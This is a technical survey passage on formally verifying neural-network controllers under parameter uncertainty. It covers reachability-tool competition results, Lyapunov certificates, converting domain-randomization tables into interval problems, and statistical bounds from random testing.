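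The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each parameter's interval is split into ten, two parameters give 100 pieces, and the six uncertain constants in the powertrain study give a million. At one second per piece, a single processor would need more than eleven days, even without splitting the starting states. Branch-and-bound tools reduce the work by splitting only the pieces they could not settle, but in the worst case the number of pieces still grows just as fast.

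### Verified, falsified and unknown

A yearly competition shows how often current tools reach each of the three possible answers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four tools on twelve control problems with neural network controllers, all run on the same hardware. In one problem, a quadrotor must climb to about one metre within five seconds and stay there. Its three position coordinates and three velocities can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4.

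CORA, a tool that describes sets with polynomials, verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN with Taylor models, also verified it, but split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach, another Taylor-model tool, returned "unknown", although its simulations suggested that the controller was correct. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only after its developers narrowed the starting intervals to ±0.004, a hundredth of their original width. Since the other two tools had verified the same controller on the original intervals, the "unknown" result came from JuliaReach's imprecision rather than a fault in the controller.

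An "unknown" result leaves open whether the controller is safe. On the spacecraft-docking problem, both CORA and JuliaReach returned "unknown", and Sasaki and colleagues report that the problem remains unsolved for another year. The simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows so fast that it soon contains states far from any simulated run. After an "unknown", the engineer can split the set, use a more precise method, shrink the interval or search for a counterexample.

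A verdict of "falsified" needs a trajectory that violates the requirement. An over-approximation that overlaps the forbidden region isn't enough, because the overlap may contain no reachable state. CORA first runs random simulations. If one appears to violate the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because rounding and integration errors could have caused the result.

Verification tools can reach different results that are all correct if they analyze different models. Three tools verified the competition's single pendulum with a controller that holds each command for 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, falsified it because immrax supports only controllers that update continuously, and with continuous updates one of the simulated pendulums enters the required range too late. A certificate is therefore valid only for the timing in its model, which a table of masses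 and frictions doesn't show.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) attribute many failures to certify safe systems to loose set approximations. Their method computes, for each state and time, the smallest safety margin that the worst disturbance signal can force from then on. If the controller is simple enough for the equations to be solved exactly, the method adds no unnecessary pessimism, and it provides the worst signal as a counterexample when the system is unsafe. For a neural network, they use bounds on its output, which are safe to use but can again be loose. Solvers usually store the margins on a grid over the state space, so treating an uncertain constant as an extra state adds a dimension to the grid.

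### One certificate for all future time

Reachability analysis covers a fixed period, such as the quadrotor's five seconds, while a Lyapunov function can cover all future time. It assigns each state $x$ a number $V(x)$, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a swing with friction. If $V$ never increases from one step to the next, a trajectory that starts in the region where $V(x) \le \rho$ stays in it. The tool therefore needs to check only one step, but from every state in the region.

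Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, used such a function to certify a pendulum balanced upright by a motor. They assumed that the real torque can differ from the commanded torque $\tilde{u}$ by up to 25%:

$$\text{torque} = (1 + 0.25\,\tilde{w})\,\tilde{u}, \qquad \tilde{w} \in [-1, 1]$$

The proof has to show that the next state $F(x, \tilde{w})$ satisfies

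$$V(F(x, \tilde{w})) \ \le\ V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } V(x) \le \rho \text{ and every } \tilde{w} \in [-1, 1]$$

Since $\tilde{w}$ can change at every step, this treats the uncertainty as a disturbance. It covers both a motor whose strength stays at a fixed factor between 0.75 and 1.25 of its nominal value and one whose strength changes within that range a hundred times a second. The mass and the friction stay fixed. An error in the mass would affect more than the torque, because the mass also divides the friction term in the pendulum's equation.

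To check the condition, Junnarkar and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe. They rewrote the "if" and "for every" as a single function that must be positive over a box of states and values of $\tilde{w}$. The verifier computes a lower bound for this function and splits the box where the bound is too low. An outer search raises and lowers $\rho$ to find the largest region that passes. Before each run, a quick attack searches for a counterexample, and if it finds one, the slower verifier is skipped. The verifier can only prove strict inequalities, and both sides of the condition are zero at the upright position, so the check leaves out a small neighbourhood around it.

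The table gives the size of the certified region in the plane of angle and angular speed.

| Method of proof | Controller | Certified area (rad²/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | Original | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| Network verifier, same certificate | Original | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Network verifier, trained certificate | Original | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| Network verifier, trained certificate | Trained as well | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

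The first three rows are for the same pendulum, controller and 25% uncertainty. The baseline replaces the sine in the gravity term and the limit on the motor torque with quadratic bounds, which turns the problem into matrix inequalities that a standard solver handles in seconds. Because these bounds are loose, the baseline can certify an area of only 0.80, a small part of the safe region. Analysing the equations directly raises the area to 6.0 without changing the certificate, and training a more flexible function $V$ raises it to 7.1.

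The controller has two internal memory values, so the full state has four dimensions. Junnarkar and colleagues projected the certified region onto the two that describe the pendulum, so the area in the table includes every combination of angle and speed that the certificate covers for at least one setting of the memory. If the controller starts with its memory at zero, the certified region may be smaller than that area.

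The method takes the 25% as given and looks for the largest region of starting states. To find the widest certified interval for a particular set of starting states, engineers would have to rerun the method with other percentages. The study reports results only for 25%.

### Which uncertainties the competition covers

None of the competition's twelve problems puts an interval on a mass, length, inertia or friction coefficient, so the results don't show how wide a parameter interval current tools can certify. This is true of both 2025 and 2026, because the 2026 edition reused the 2025 problems. Almost all the uncertainty is in the starting states, as these examples show.

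| Problem | Range of starting states | Plant constants |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | Angle 1.0 to 1.175, angular speed 0 to 0.2 | Mass 0.5, length 0.5, no friction |
| Quadrotor | Positions and velocities −0.4 to 0.4 | Mass 1.4, three fixed inertias |
| Spacecraft docking | Coordinates 70 to 106, velocities −0.28 to 0.28 | Mass 12 kg |
| Cart and pole | Position and angle −0.1 to 0.1 | Pole mass 0.08 kg, length 0.41 m, fixed friction |

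One exception is the unicycle problem, a simplified car whose acceleration has an unknown error of at most 0.0001. Over the ten-second test, this error can directly change the speed by at most 0.001, a tenth of the width of the starting speed interval. The powertrain study, by comparison, randomized its constants by 50% in each direction. JuliaReach treats the acceleration error as an unknown constant, using the extra-state method described above.

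The intervals are no wider because of the choice of problems. Any of the tools could take a quadrotor's mass as an additional state, but the competition didn't measure how much more computation that would take. If CROWN-Reach had to cut a mass interval into ten pieces, and each took as long as the original problem, its 58 minutes would become almost ten hours. CORA's time of 33 seconds suggests that a better description of the sets could avoid much of that. The number of pieces also depends on the policy. On a navigation problem, CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for an ordinary network and 25 for one trained to be easier to verify. All the competition networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons.

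The other exception is an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in which a network advises a pilot to climb or descend and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. For most advisories, the permitted accelerations lie within about 14% of a middle value, a range about as wide as a modest randomization range. Covering all sequences of choices is difficult, so the organizers allowed tools to analyze a pilot who either always picks the middle value or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. For one of the four initial climb rates, −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system with the middle value but falsified it with the worst-case value, so checking only the middle value would have missed a failure at the edge of the range.

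## Turning a randomization table into a verification problem

The verification competition leaves open whether a verifier could take over the ranges that an engineer used for training, but published randomization tables are detailed enough to try the conversion on paper, row by row. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HiFAR*, trained the Booster T1, a humanoid robot 118 cm tall, to stand up after a fall. They randomized these quantities:

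| Quantity | Numbers in the table | Operation | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 0.8 to 1.2 | Scaling | Uniform |
| Mass of other links | 0.98 to 1.02 | Scaling | Uniform |
| Torso centre of mass | −0.1 to 0.1 | Additive | Uniform |
| Other centres of mass | −0.005 to 0.005 | Additive | Uniform |
| Joint stiffness | 0.95 to 1.05 | Scaling | Uniform |
| Joint damping | 0.95 to 1.05 | Scaling | Uniform |
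| Terrain friction | 0.1 to 2.0 | Additive | Uniform |
| Terrain compliance | 0.5 to 1.5 | Additive | Uniform |
| Terrain restitution | 0.1 to 0.9 | Additive | Uniform |
| Horizontal position of the base | −1 to 1 | Additive | Uniform |
| Joint position | 0 and 0.05 | Additive | Gaussian |
| Linear velocity of the base | 0 and 0.1 | Additive | Gaussian |

Ikemoto (2025), in *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters*, used a much easier plant, a pendulum that the policy has to swing up and balance:

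$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.05\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + 0.05\left(9.81 \sin\theta_t - \frac{c}{m}\,\omega_t + \frac{10}{m}\,a_t\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\omega$ the angular speed and $a_t$ the motor command, between −1 and 1. The simulator draws the mass $m$ uniformly from 0.1 to 2.0 and the damping $c$ from 0 to 2.0.

### Uniform rows

The T1's torso weighs 11.7 kg in the standard simulation, so a scaling of 0.8 to 1.2 becomes an interval from about 9.4 to 14.0 kg. The verifier covers exactly the masses the simulator can sample. The verification problem omits the sampling distribution because a worst-case claim must hold for every mass in the interval, regardless of its probability. The pendulum's two rows convert the same way.

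For an additive row, the engineer also needs the baseline. Terrain friction runs from 0.1 to 2.0 only if the simulator adds the draw to zero. With a baseline of 1.0, it would run from 1.1 to 3.0. The restitution row suggests the baseline is zero. Restitution is the ratio of rebound speed to impact speed, so it shouldn't exceed 1, and the row already goes up to 0.9.

The stiffness and damping rows concern the motors. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Booster Gym*, describe the training software that HiFAR builds on, in which each motor computes its torque from the joint angle $q$ and a target angle $q_{\text{des}}$:

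$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

The policy sets the target 50 times a second, and the motor applies the formula at a higher rate. A verifier therefore has to include this formula in the plant, with one interval for $k_p$ and another for $k_d$.

The row for the base's horizontal position needs no interval on flat ground, since a robot that starts a metre to the left behaves the same way. On rough terrain, the starting position matters because it determines which bumps lie under the robot.

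One row can stand for many parameters. For a robot with 12 driven joints and 12 links besides the torso, the nine rows for the body and the ground cover 79 parameters if every joint and link gets its own draw. They cover 13 if all joints share one factor and all links share one set of offsets. The table doesn't show which applies. Cutting each interval in half gives 8,192 pieces with 13 parameters and about $6 \times 10^{23}$ with 79.

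### Correlated parameters

A box contains every combination of the values in its intervals. If training made some parameters depend on others, the box includes combinations outside the training range.

This can happen through a seemingly harmless change of variables. The pendulum's mass and damping enter its equation only as $p = 1/m$ and $r = c/m$. An engineer might prefer to verify over $p$ and $r$, because the next speed is then linear in each of them. Their ranges are 0.5 to 10 for $p$ and 0 to 20 for $r$. But $r = cp$ and $c$ is at most 2, so $r$ can't exceed $2p$. About 47% of the box formed by these ranges is above that limit and matches no pendulum in the training range. One corner is a 2 kg pendulum with a damping of 40, twenty times the maximum. A proof over this box still covers the training range, but it may fail because of a pendulum outside that range. Adding the constraint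 $r \le 2p$ makes the conversion exact again, if the tool accepts constraints.

In the quadcopter study by Ferede and colleagues, the possible values of the four coefficients built on one shared value form a zonotope, a shape made by adding independent ranges along fixed directions. A tool that works with zonotopes can represent this set exactly. A box would also include drones whose coefficients differ from one another by far more than the training allowed. Boxes are similarly loose around the normal distributions that offline methods fit. If two parameters have a correlation of 0.95, an ellipse of equal likelihood fills only a quarter of the box around it.

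### Gaussian rows

The entry "0 and 0.05" for joint position is most naturally a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 radians. It can't be a range, because the distribution is Gaussian and has no endpoints. The entry is listed beside the position and velocity of the base, so it probably perturbs the pose at the start of an episode.

With a cut-off at three standard deviations, or ±0.15 radians, a single draw has a 0.27% chance of falling outside, and at least one of 12 independent joints has a 3.2% chance of doing so. If a verifier proves that the robot is safe from every starting pose within the cut-off, the violation probability is at most 3.2%. The worst-case proof then gives a probabilistic bound $\varepsilon$, equal to the probability of starting outside the cut-off, which the engineer should state along with the interval.

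The chance that an episode leaves the box depends heavily on how often the simulator draws. Yan and colleagues use the same standard deviation, 0.05, for noise on the joint sensors of their walking robots, but redraw it at every step. With 12 joints and the 1,500 control steps of a Booster Gym episode, that makes 18,000 draws. About 49 of them would fall outside ±0.15, so practically every episode would leave the box. Reducing the chance to about 1% would require a cut-off of five standard deviations, which allows an error of up to 14 degrees at each joint.

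Verifiers can handle sensor noise if it is bounded. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) accounts for noise in the measurements and the plant, and demonstrates the method on a quadrotor model. However, the proof then has to allow for the largest error at every joint and every step, even though independent errors would mostly cancel out.

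### Friction and contact

Friction acts only while two surfaces touch. In the usual model, a foot that presses on the floor with force $N$ sticks as long as the sideways force is below $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Beyond that it slides, and friction opposes the sliding with a force of exactly $\mu N$. A model whose equations switch between modes, such as sticking, sliding and being in the air, is a hybrid system.

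In a vertical plane, each contact point has four modes (in the air, sticking, sliding left and sliding right), so eight points on a robot's feet, knees, hands and torso give 65,536 combinations. A verifier only has to follow the combinations its current set can reach. But with friction anywhere between 0.1 and 2.0, the set soon contains both slipping and sticking robots, and each new contact can split it again.

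*Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) avoids listing the modes. It describes each contact by its gap and its force. Neither can be negative, and at least one is always zero, since the ground pushes on a foot only when the two touch. A ReLU neuron has the same structure. Its output $y = \max(0, z)$ satisfies $y \ge 0$, $y - z \ge 0$ and $y\,(y - z) = 0$. The network and the contacts can therefore be written as one system of conditions, and proving stability becomes a problem in matrix inequalities. The examples include several simultaneous contacts. However, the plant has to be linear apart from the contacts and the neurons, and a robot rising from the floor turns through large angles, which makes its dynamics nonlinear. The friction coefficient also appears in the system's matrices, so a proof for one value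 doesn't automatically extend to an interval.

The powertrain has a much simpler contact problem, because the backlash only switches between touching and not touching. Yonezawa and colleagues avoid the modes by working with a linear nominal model and treating everything it misses as an added term $\Delta$. This term covers the backlash and the ±50% errors in the six parameters. Their controller adds the network's output to that of a conventional controller. If the outside disturbance never exceeds $\bar w$, the network's output $\bar u$ and the mismatch $\bar\Delta$, then the state $X$ of plant and conventional controller eventually satisfies

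$$\|X\| \ \le\ K\,(\beta_1 \bar w + \beta_2 \bar u + \beta_3 \bar\Delta)$$

where $K$ and the three weights $\beta$ follow from the conventional design. This turns the whole randomization table into a single number, $\bar\Delta$. The result is very conservative, since it allows the mismatch to push in the worst direction at every moment. The network appears only through its output limit, so the same bound would hold for an untrained network. There is also a gap to close before using it. The mismatch from a wrong mass or damping grows with the motion, so $\bar\Delta$ is valid only within some operating region, and the engineer has to check that the trajectories stay within that region.

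### Delay and irregular timing

The HiFAR table has no row for delay, although Booster Gym simulates communication delays. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025), a study of whole-body humanoid control, has a row for control delay, which is drawn uniformly from 20 to 40 milliseconds. For a policy that runs at 50 Hz, this is one to two control periods.

Verifiers usually assume no delay. In the loop that Shen and Chou describe, the controller reads the state at the start of each period, and its command takes effect immediately and stays constant until the next period. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) uses a more realistic model in which a command computed during one period takes effect at the start of the next. The computing time can then vary, as long as it stays below one period. An engineer can make the hardware match this model by holding each command until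 the next period starts.

A constant delay of $d$ whole periods converts exactly if the verifier stores the commands that are still on their way:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, u_{t-d},\, w_t;\ \xi), \qquad \text{full state} = (x_t,\, u_{t-1},\, \dots,\, u_{t-d})$$

This adds 24 dimensions for a robot with 12 joints and a delay of two periods. The delay can also change the certified intervals of the other parameters. With immediate braking, a 1.18 kg trolley stopped right at the barrier, 0.59 m away. If each braking command arrives two steps late, the same trolley rolls 0.5925 m before reversing slightly, so it hits the barrier. The largest safe mass drops to about 1.174 kg.

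A delay of 27 milliseconds isn't a whole number of periods, so the new command arrives partway through one. If the delay can be anywhere between 20 and 40 milliseconds, the verifier has to cover every possible arrival time. If the delay also changes from step to step, as in the study by Yan and colleagues, the verifier has to cover every sequence of arrival times.

Some certificates hold for any constant delay. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, study a neural controller on a linear plant whose coefficients lie in intervals. They enclose the network between two linear functions and check one matrix at the lower end of the intervals and one at the upper end. This runs orders of magnitude faster than the established method based on matrix inequalities, but it requires the strong assumption that no state that starts out positive can become negative.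 The delayed trolley violates this assumption when it rolls backwards. So does any controller that balances the pendulum, at least when the states are angle and angular speed. Such a controller must push back harder than gravity pulls, which gives a negative value to a coefficient that the method requires to be positive or zero.

Irregular sampling is a related problem, because processors that share their time with other tasks don't start every control period on time. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (2026) guarantees stability for every sequence of timing errors within a stated bound, but for linear plants and without neural networks. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, verify neural controllers, including one for an inverted pendulum. Their proof covers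 the irregular timing produced by a rule that determines when the controller needs a new measurement, which differs from arbitrary interruptions.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that most verification methods for neural control loops assume a fixed period. They add that a faster controller usually performs better but takes more steps to cover the same time, so errors accumulate and the verified region shrinks. Their own method assumes continuous updates. They acknowledge that real systems neither keep an exactly fixed period nor update continuously, and leave variable rates to future work.

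### What the table leaves out

Some conditions that matter are missing from the table. Chen and colleagues apply random pushes during training but don't list their size, and the motors' torque limit isn't listed there either. When they reduced that limit to 75% in tests, the robot got up from its back in only six of ten runs. A verifier needs a value or an interval for both the push size and the torque limit.

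Even when every row has an interval, the simulator and the verifier may use different equations. For the pendulum with $m = 0.1$ and $c = 2$, damping removes all the angular speed in one simulated step, because $1 - 0.05 \cdot 20 = 0$. Under the differential equation, damping would leave about 37% of the speed after the same time. A proof about the simulator's equation is therefore not a proof about the differential equation, and the engineer has to decide which one to verify.

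For the T1 the difference is much larger. Booster Gym trains in a simulator that uses the physics engine PhysX, and Wang and colleagues list inaccurate contact forces among its limitations. Compliance and restitution are inputs to that engine's contact calculation, but a verifier would need the equations for the calculation itself. Some friction models also allow several outcomes from the same state, as the examples by Aydinoglu and colleagues show, and a proof has to cover all of them rather than only the one a simulator computes.

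Policies that use memory are also harder to verify. The HiFAR policy uses Rapid Motor Adaptation, in which a network estimates the robot's hidden properties from its recent history. A verifier can treat this history as part of the state, but with Booster Gym's 47 observations per step, even ten steps add 470 dimensions. Recurrent networks, such as the one Yan and colleagues use, compress the past into a hidden state instead. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that current methods cannot effectively verify recurrent policies, partly because some divide the hidden state into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the state's dimension.

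That verdict may be slightly too harsh. Junnarkar and colleagues certified a pendulum controller with two memory values, and Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact reachable sets for closed-loop recurrent ReLU networks. But Zhang and Xu also replace the plant with a recurrent network, so their sets are exact only for the two networks together. A proof about the original plant would need a bound on the difference between it and the network that replaces it. These limits are unfortunate for anyone who wants both wide ranges and proofs, because memory lets a policy adapt to the plant it controls.

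A verifier also needs a safety property, and the reward doesn't supply one. HiFAR's reward adds up 14 terms, including height, posture, torque and smoothness, so a good score on one can offset a bad score on another. Booster Gym also raises negative rewards to zero at each step so that the policy gains nothing by ending an episode early, but this means a bad step and a disastrous one can receive the same reward. Ikemoto counts a policy as poor if its total reward over 1,000 steps falls below −1,500. A pendulum that hangs down falls below that total after 152 steps, or 7.6 seconds, so the threshold roughly measures how quickly the policy gets the pendulum upright. The engineer has to write the requirement separately, for example "upright within 20 seconds and within 0.1 radians from then on". Booster Gym's rules for ending a walking episode, such as when the base is too low, come closer to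 a safety property, but they don't suit a robot that starts on the floor.

The proof also has to cover the same duration as training. A Booster Gym episode lasts up to 30 seconds (1,500 control steps), six times as long as the quadrotor problem in the competition. When time runs out, the training algorithm estimates the rewards that would have followed, so it treats the task as continuing, whereas a bounded proof covers nothing after its last step. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that no algorithm can decide reachability in every case over unlimited time, because a network acting repeatedly on a plant is in effect a recurrent network, and recurrent networks can imitate a general-purpose computer. Individual systems may still have a proof, for example through a Lyapunov function.

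Finally, the table doesn't show how often the simulator redraws each value, and that frequency determines whether the verifier should treat the value as an extra state or as a disturbance. An engineer who doesn't know the frequency has to treat the value as a disturbance, and then verify the policy for masses and frictions that change every 20 milliseconds.

### Which conversions work

"Exact" in this table means that the verifier's problem covers the same cases as training. A tool may still be unable to solve it.

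| Training setup | Verifier's version | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform masses, centres of mass, motor gains | Intervals | Exact |
| Gaussian rows | Interval up to a cut-off | Exact inside, with a stated probability outside |
| Correlated parameters | Box | Conservative, but exact if the tool accepts the constraints |
| Values fixed per episode | Extra states | Exact |
| Values fixed per episode | Disturbances | Conservative |
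| Constant delay in whole periods | Stored commands | Exact |
| Varying delay or sampling | All permitted timings | Conservative, with existing proofs limited to special cases |
| Backlash | Bounded mismatch | Conservative |
| A few contacts on a simplified plant | Modes or complementarity conditions | Exact for that model |
| A humanoid's contacts as the simulator computes them | Equations of the contact solver | No known method |
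| Policy with memory | Memory as extra states | Exact, but practical only for small cases |
| Episode of fixed length | Same number of steps | Exact |
| Unlimited operation | Lyapunov function or similar | Conservative, with no method that always succeeds |
| Reward | None | The engineer has to write a separate property |

The pendulum's randomization table can be turned completely into a verification problem once someone writes the property to be proved. HiFAR's table cannot, even though most of its rows are simple intervals, because the robot touches the floor throughout the task, so a proof about its torso mass also needs the contact model.

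### How the two sets can lie

If the conversion succeeds and the verifier certifies some set, the deployer can compare that set with the training range. The comparison has to include every randomized parameter. A certificate for torso masses from 9 to 15 kg at a friction of exactly 1.0 covers almost none of HiFAR's training range, even though its mass interval is wider, because the chance of drawing a friction of exactly 1.0 is zero.

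Suppose first that the training range lies inside the certified interval. For the trolley, certified from 0.8 to 1.18 kg, this would be the case if the simulator drew masses from 0.9 to 1.1 kg. The deployer can then conclude that, under the verifier's model, the controller is safe for every plant it could have been trained on, whatever the training distribution. The same holds for certified masses outside the training range, because the proof doesn't depend on how the controller was made, although the controller may perform poorly at those masses.

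The original training range of 0.8 to 1.2 kg contains the certified interval, and the certificate alone supports only the 5% bound on the violation probability for masses drawn uniformly from that range. The deployer can conclude that a particular trolley is safe only after establishing that its mass is at most 1.18 kg. Training on heavier masses adds nothing to the proof. In the trolley example, the masses in the training range above 1.18 kg are known to be unsafe, but in general, values outside the certified interval may only be unproven.

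The sets can also overlap only in part, and HiFAR's tests suggest that this could happen with the T1. With a torso 9.4 kg heavier than normal, 80% above its nominal mass and far outside the training range, the robot still got up in all ten runs from its back and all ten from its front. With friction at 0.1, the lower end of the training range, it failed in all ten runs from its front. Ten runs per setting don't certify anything, but a certified set might include heavy robots on normal ground that training didn't cover and exclude slippery ground that it did. The deployer could then claim both training experience and proof only for the overlap.

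Lastly, the two sets may use different coordinates. This is harmless for the pendulum, because anyone can convert mass and damping to $1/m$ and $c/m$ and back. But Chen and colleagues trained in one simulator and ran the friction tests in another, Webots, and a friction of 0.1 may not have the same effect in both. A compliance of 0.5 in PhysX may have no counterpart in a verifier's contact model. Without a translation, the deployer can't say that either set contains the other, even if the numbers are identical. The certificate then supports a claim only about the verifier's model, and showing that the real robot fits that model is a separate task.

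## What success on random draws proves

Many trained policies have no certified interval, either because nobody can convert the training table into a verification problem, as with HiFAR, or because the verifier returns "unknown". The evidence for these policies is simulated runs with random parameters, often millions of them. What these runs prove depends on whether they happened during or after training, and on the distribution the parameters were drawn from.

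### A failure that the average hides

Suppose a plant has six uncertain parameters, like the powertrain, and the policy fails only in a small pocket of the training range. The pocket is one tenth as wide as the range on each axis, so it fills $0.1^6$ of the box, or one millionth. In 10,000 training episodes with uniform draws, the chance that every episode misses the pocket is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

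In ten million episodes, about ten land in the pocket. The failures appear in the training data but have little influence, because the pocket has a weight of one millionth in the objective. If the return lies between 0 and 1, fixing the policy throughout the pocket raises the average return by at most 0.000001. Adding 0.00001 to the return everywhere else raises the average about ten times as much, even if the policy still fails in the pocket.

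If returns have a known maximum, a high average limits the probability of a low return. For example, if the maximum is 1 and the true average is 0.99, at most 2% of draws can have a return of 0.5 or less, since a larger share would pull the average below 0.99. We can't tell from the average which plants those draws are.

In the linear-quadratic problems of the first section, however, a plant that the controller fails to stabilize has infinite cost. The average cost is therefore infinite if such plants have any nonzero probability, even one in a million, as Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. But an algorithm that averages over a finite sample can miss these plants.

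The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* trains on 50 sampled pendulums, whose mass $m$ and length $l$ each vary by up to 25% around 1, and it preserves stability for those 50. In this model, holding a pendulum upright requires a gain on the angle of more than $10\,ml$. A gain of 15 is too weak if $ml$ exceeds 1.5, which is true of 0.5% of the range. Fifty random draws miss all of these pendulums 78% of the time. The average of the linear quadratic objective over the sample is then finite, although the average over the full range is infinite.

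### Fresh tests of a finished policy

The engineer gets much better evidence by freezing the policy and drawing new parameter vectors. Suppose $N$ independent draws from $p$ produce no failure. If the violation probability were above $\varepsilon$, each draw would pass with a probability below $1 - \varepsilon$, and all $N$ would pass with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The engineer picks a small number $\delta$ and makes $N$ large enough that $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta$. Taking logarithms gives

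$$N \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

Setting $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$ requires 459 tests. A policy that fails on more than 1% of draws ($\varepsilon$) has less than a 1% chance ($\delta$) of passing all of them. The required number of tests does not depend on the number of parameters, so 459 are enough for one uncertain mass or for the 79 parameters that HiFAR's table may contain.

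| Bound $\varepsilon$ on the violation probability | Tests for 99% confidence | Tests for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.0001% | 4,605,168 | 13,815,504 |

Raising the confidence takes few extra runs, because $N$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, but lowering $\varepsilon$ takes many. To lower the bound to one millionth, the size of the pocket, the engineer needs 4.6 million runs without a failure.

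Work by Tempo, Bai and Dabbene and by Khargonekar and Tikku introduced the bound to robust control in the 1990s. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* gives a version that needs no pass mark. The engineer tests 459 randomly drawn plants and records the smallest safety margin. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of plants have a smaller margin. Researchers call this probabilistic worst-case performance, although the true worst case may lie in the remaining 1%.

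The bound is for one policy and one round of tests. An engineer who tests, finds a failure, retrains and tests again gets another chance to pass by luck each time. One remedy is to draw a new and larger set of tests in each round. In round $k$, with no failures allowed, a sufficient number is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2 k^2}{6\,\delta}$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, this requires 511 tests in the first round and 971 in the tenth. The chance of ever accepting a policy with a violation probability above 1% stays below 1%, however many rounds there are. Reusing old draws would break the guarantee, because the new policy may have been trained to pass them.

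Allowing no failures can also reject a policy that is good enough. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* gives an example where every candidate fails on at least 7.4% of draws, while the tolerance is 10%. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the formula above gives 98 tests for the first round, and the best candidate passes all of them only 0.05% of the time. The engineer can avoid this by deciding in advance to accept a few failures and running more tests. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, allowing one failure raises the number of tests required from 459 to 662.

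### Samples that shape the design

Training episodes aren't fresh tests of the final policy, because most of them ran earlier versions of it and the optimizer then changed the policy in response to them. A bound for a policy chosen using samples has to account for that choice.

If the engineer picks from $n$ finished candidates, the chance that at least one bad candidate passes all the tests is at most $n\,(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Choosing among 1,000 saved policies therefore takes 1,146 tests instead of 459. In principle the same argument covers training itself, since a stored network has finitely many possible settings. The powertrain network has 4,096 weights between its two hidden layers. At 32 bits each, these weights alone allow $2^{131{,}072}$ settings, and a bound that covers all of them requires the trained network to pass about nine million samples without a failure. If the finished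 network is instead tested on fresh draws, passing 459 of them in a row gives the same 1% bound.

The scenario approach, a method from robust control, uses samples to design the controller. It draws $N$ parameter vectors and finds the cheapest design that meets the requirement for all of them. The guarantee then covers parameter vectors that the optimizer never saw, without further tests, if the number of samples satisfies

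$$N \ \ge\ \frac{a + j + \sqrt{2aj}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $a = \ln(1/\delta)$ and $j$ is one less than the number of design variables. Two variables need 865 samples at $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, and 4,096 would need about 430,000. The theorem also requires the constraint to be convex in the design variables, meaning that if two designs meet the requirement, every blend of them does too. This fails for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. The scenario approach therefore gives no guarantee for a policy trained in the usual way, even with enough samples.

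### Plants from a different distribution

The 1% bound is for plants drawn from $p$, the distribution used in the tests. The plants that leave the factory follow some other distribution $q$. If its density is nowhere more than $\kappa$ times that of $p$, then

$$\Pr_q[\text{failure}] \ =\ \int_{\text{failures}} q(\xi)\,d\xi \ \le\ \kappa \int_{\text{failures}} p(\xi)\,d\xi \ \le\ \kappa\,\varepsilon$$

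The bound is tight for the trolley. When masses are drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2 kg, 5% of trolleys are heavier than 1.18 kg and hit the barrier. If the real masses are instead uniform between 1.1 and 1.2 kg, the density there is four times as high, and 20% of trolleys hit the barrier.

$\kappa$ grows quickly with the number of parameters. A fleet whose six parameters each vary over half the tested range has $\kappa = 2^6 = 64$, so a 1% bound becomes 64%. To guarantee 1% for the fleet, the engineer would need about 29,500 tests on the wide range, or 459 on the narrow one if its location is known.

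A single robot has one fixed parameter vector, so all the probability of $q$ is on one point, no finite $\kappa$ exists, and the bound no longer applies. The robot either has the problem or doesn't, and if it does, the problem can recur on every run. The engineer can still treat the robot as a random draw from a production line that follows $p$, or treat $p$ as a description of what is unknown about the robot. In either case the 1% depends on $p$ being right, which the simulated tests can't show.

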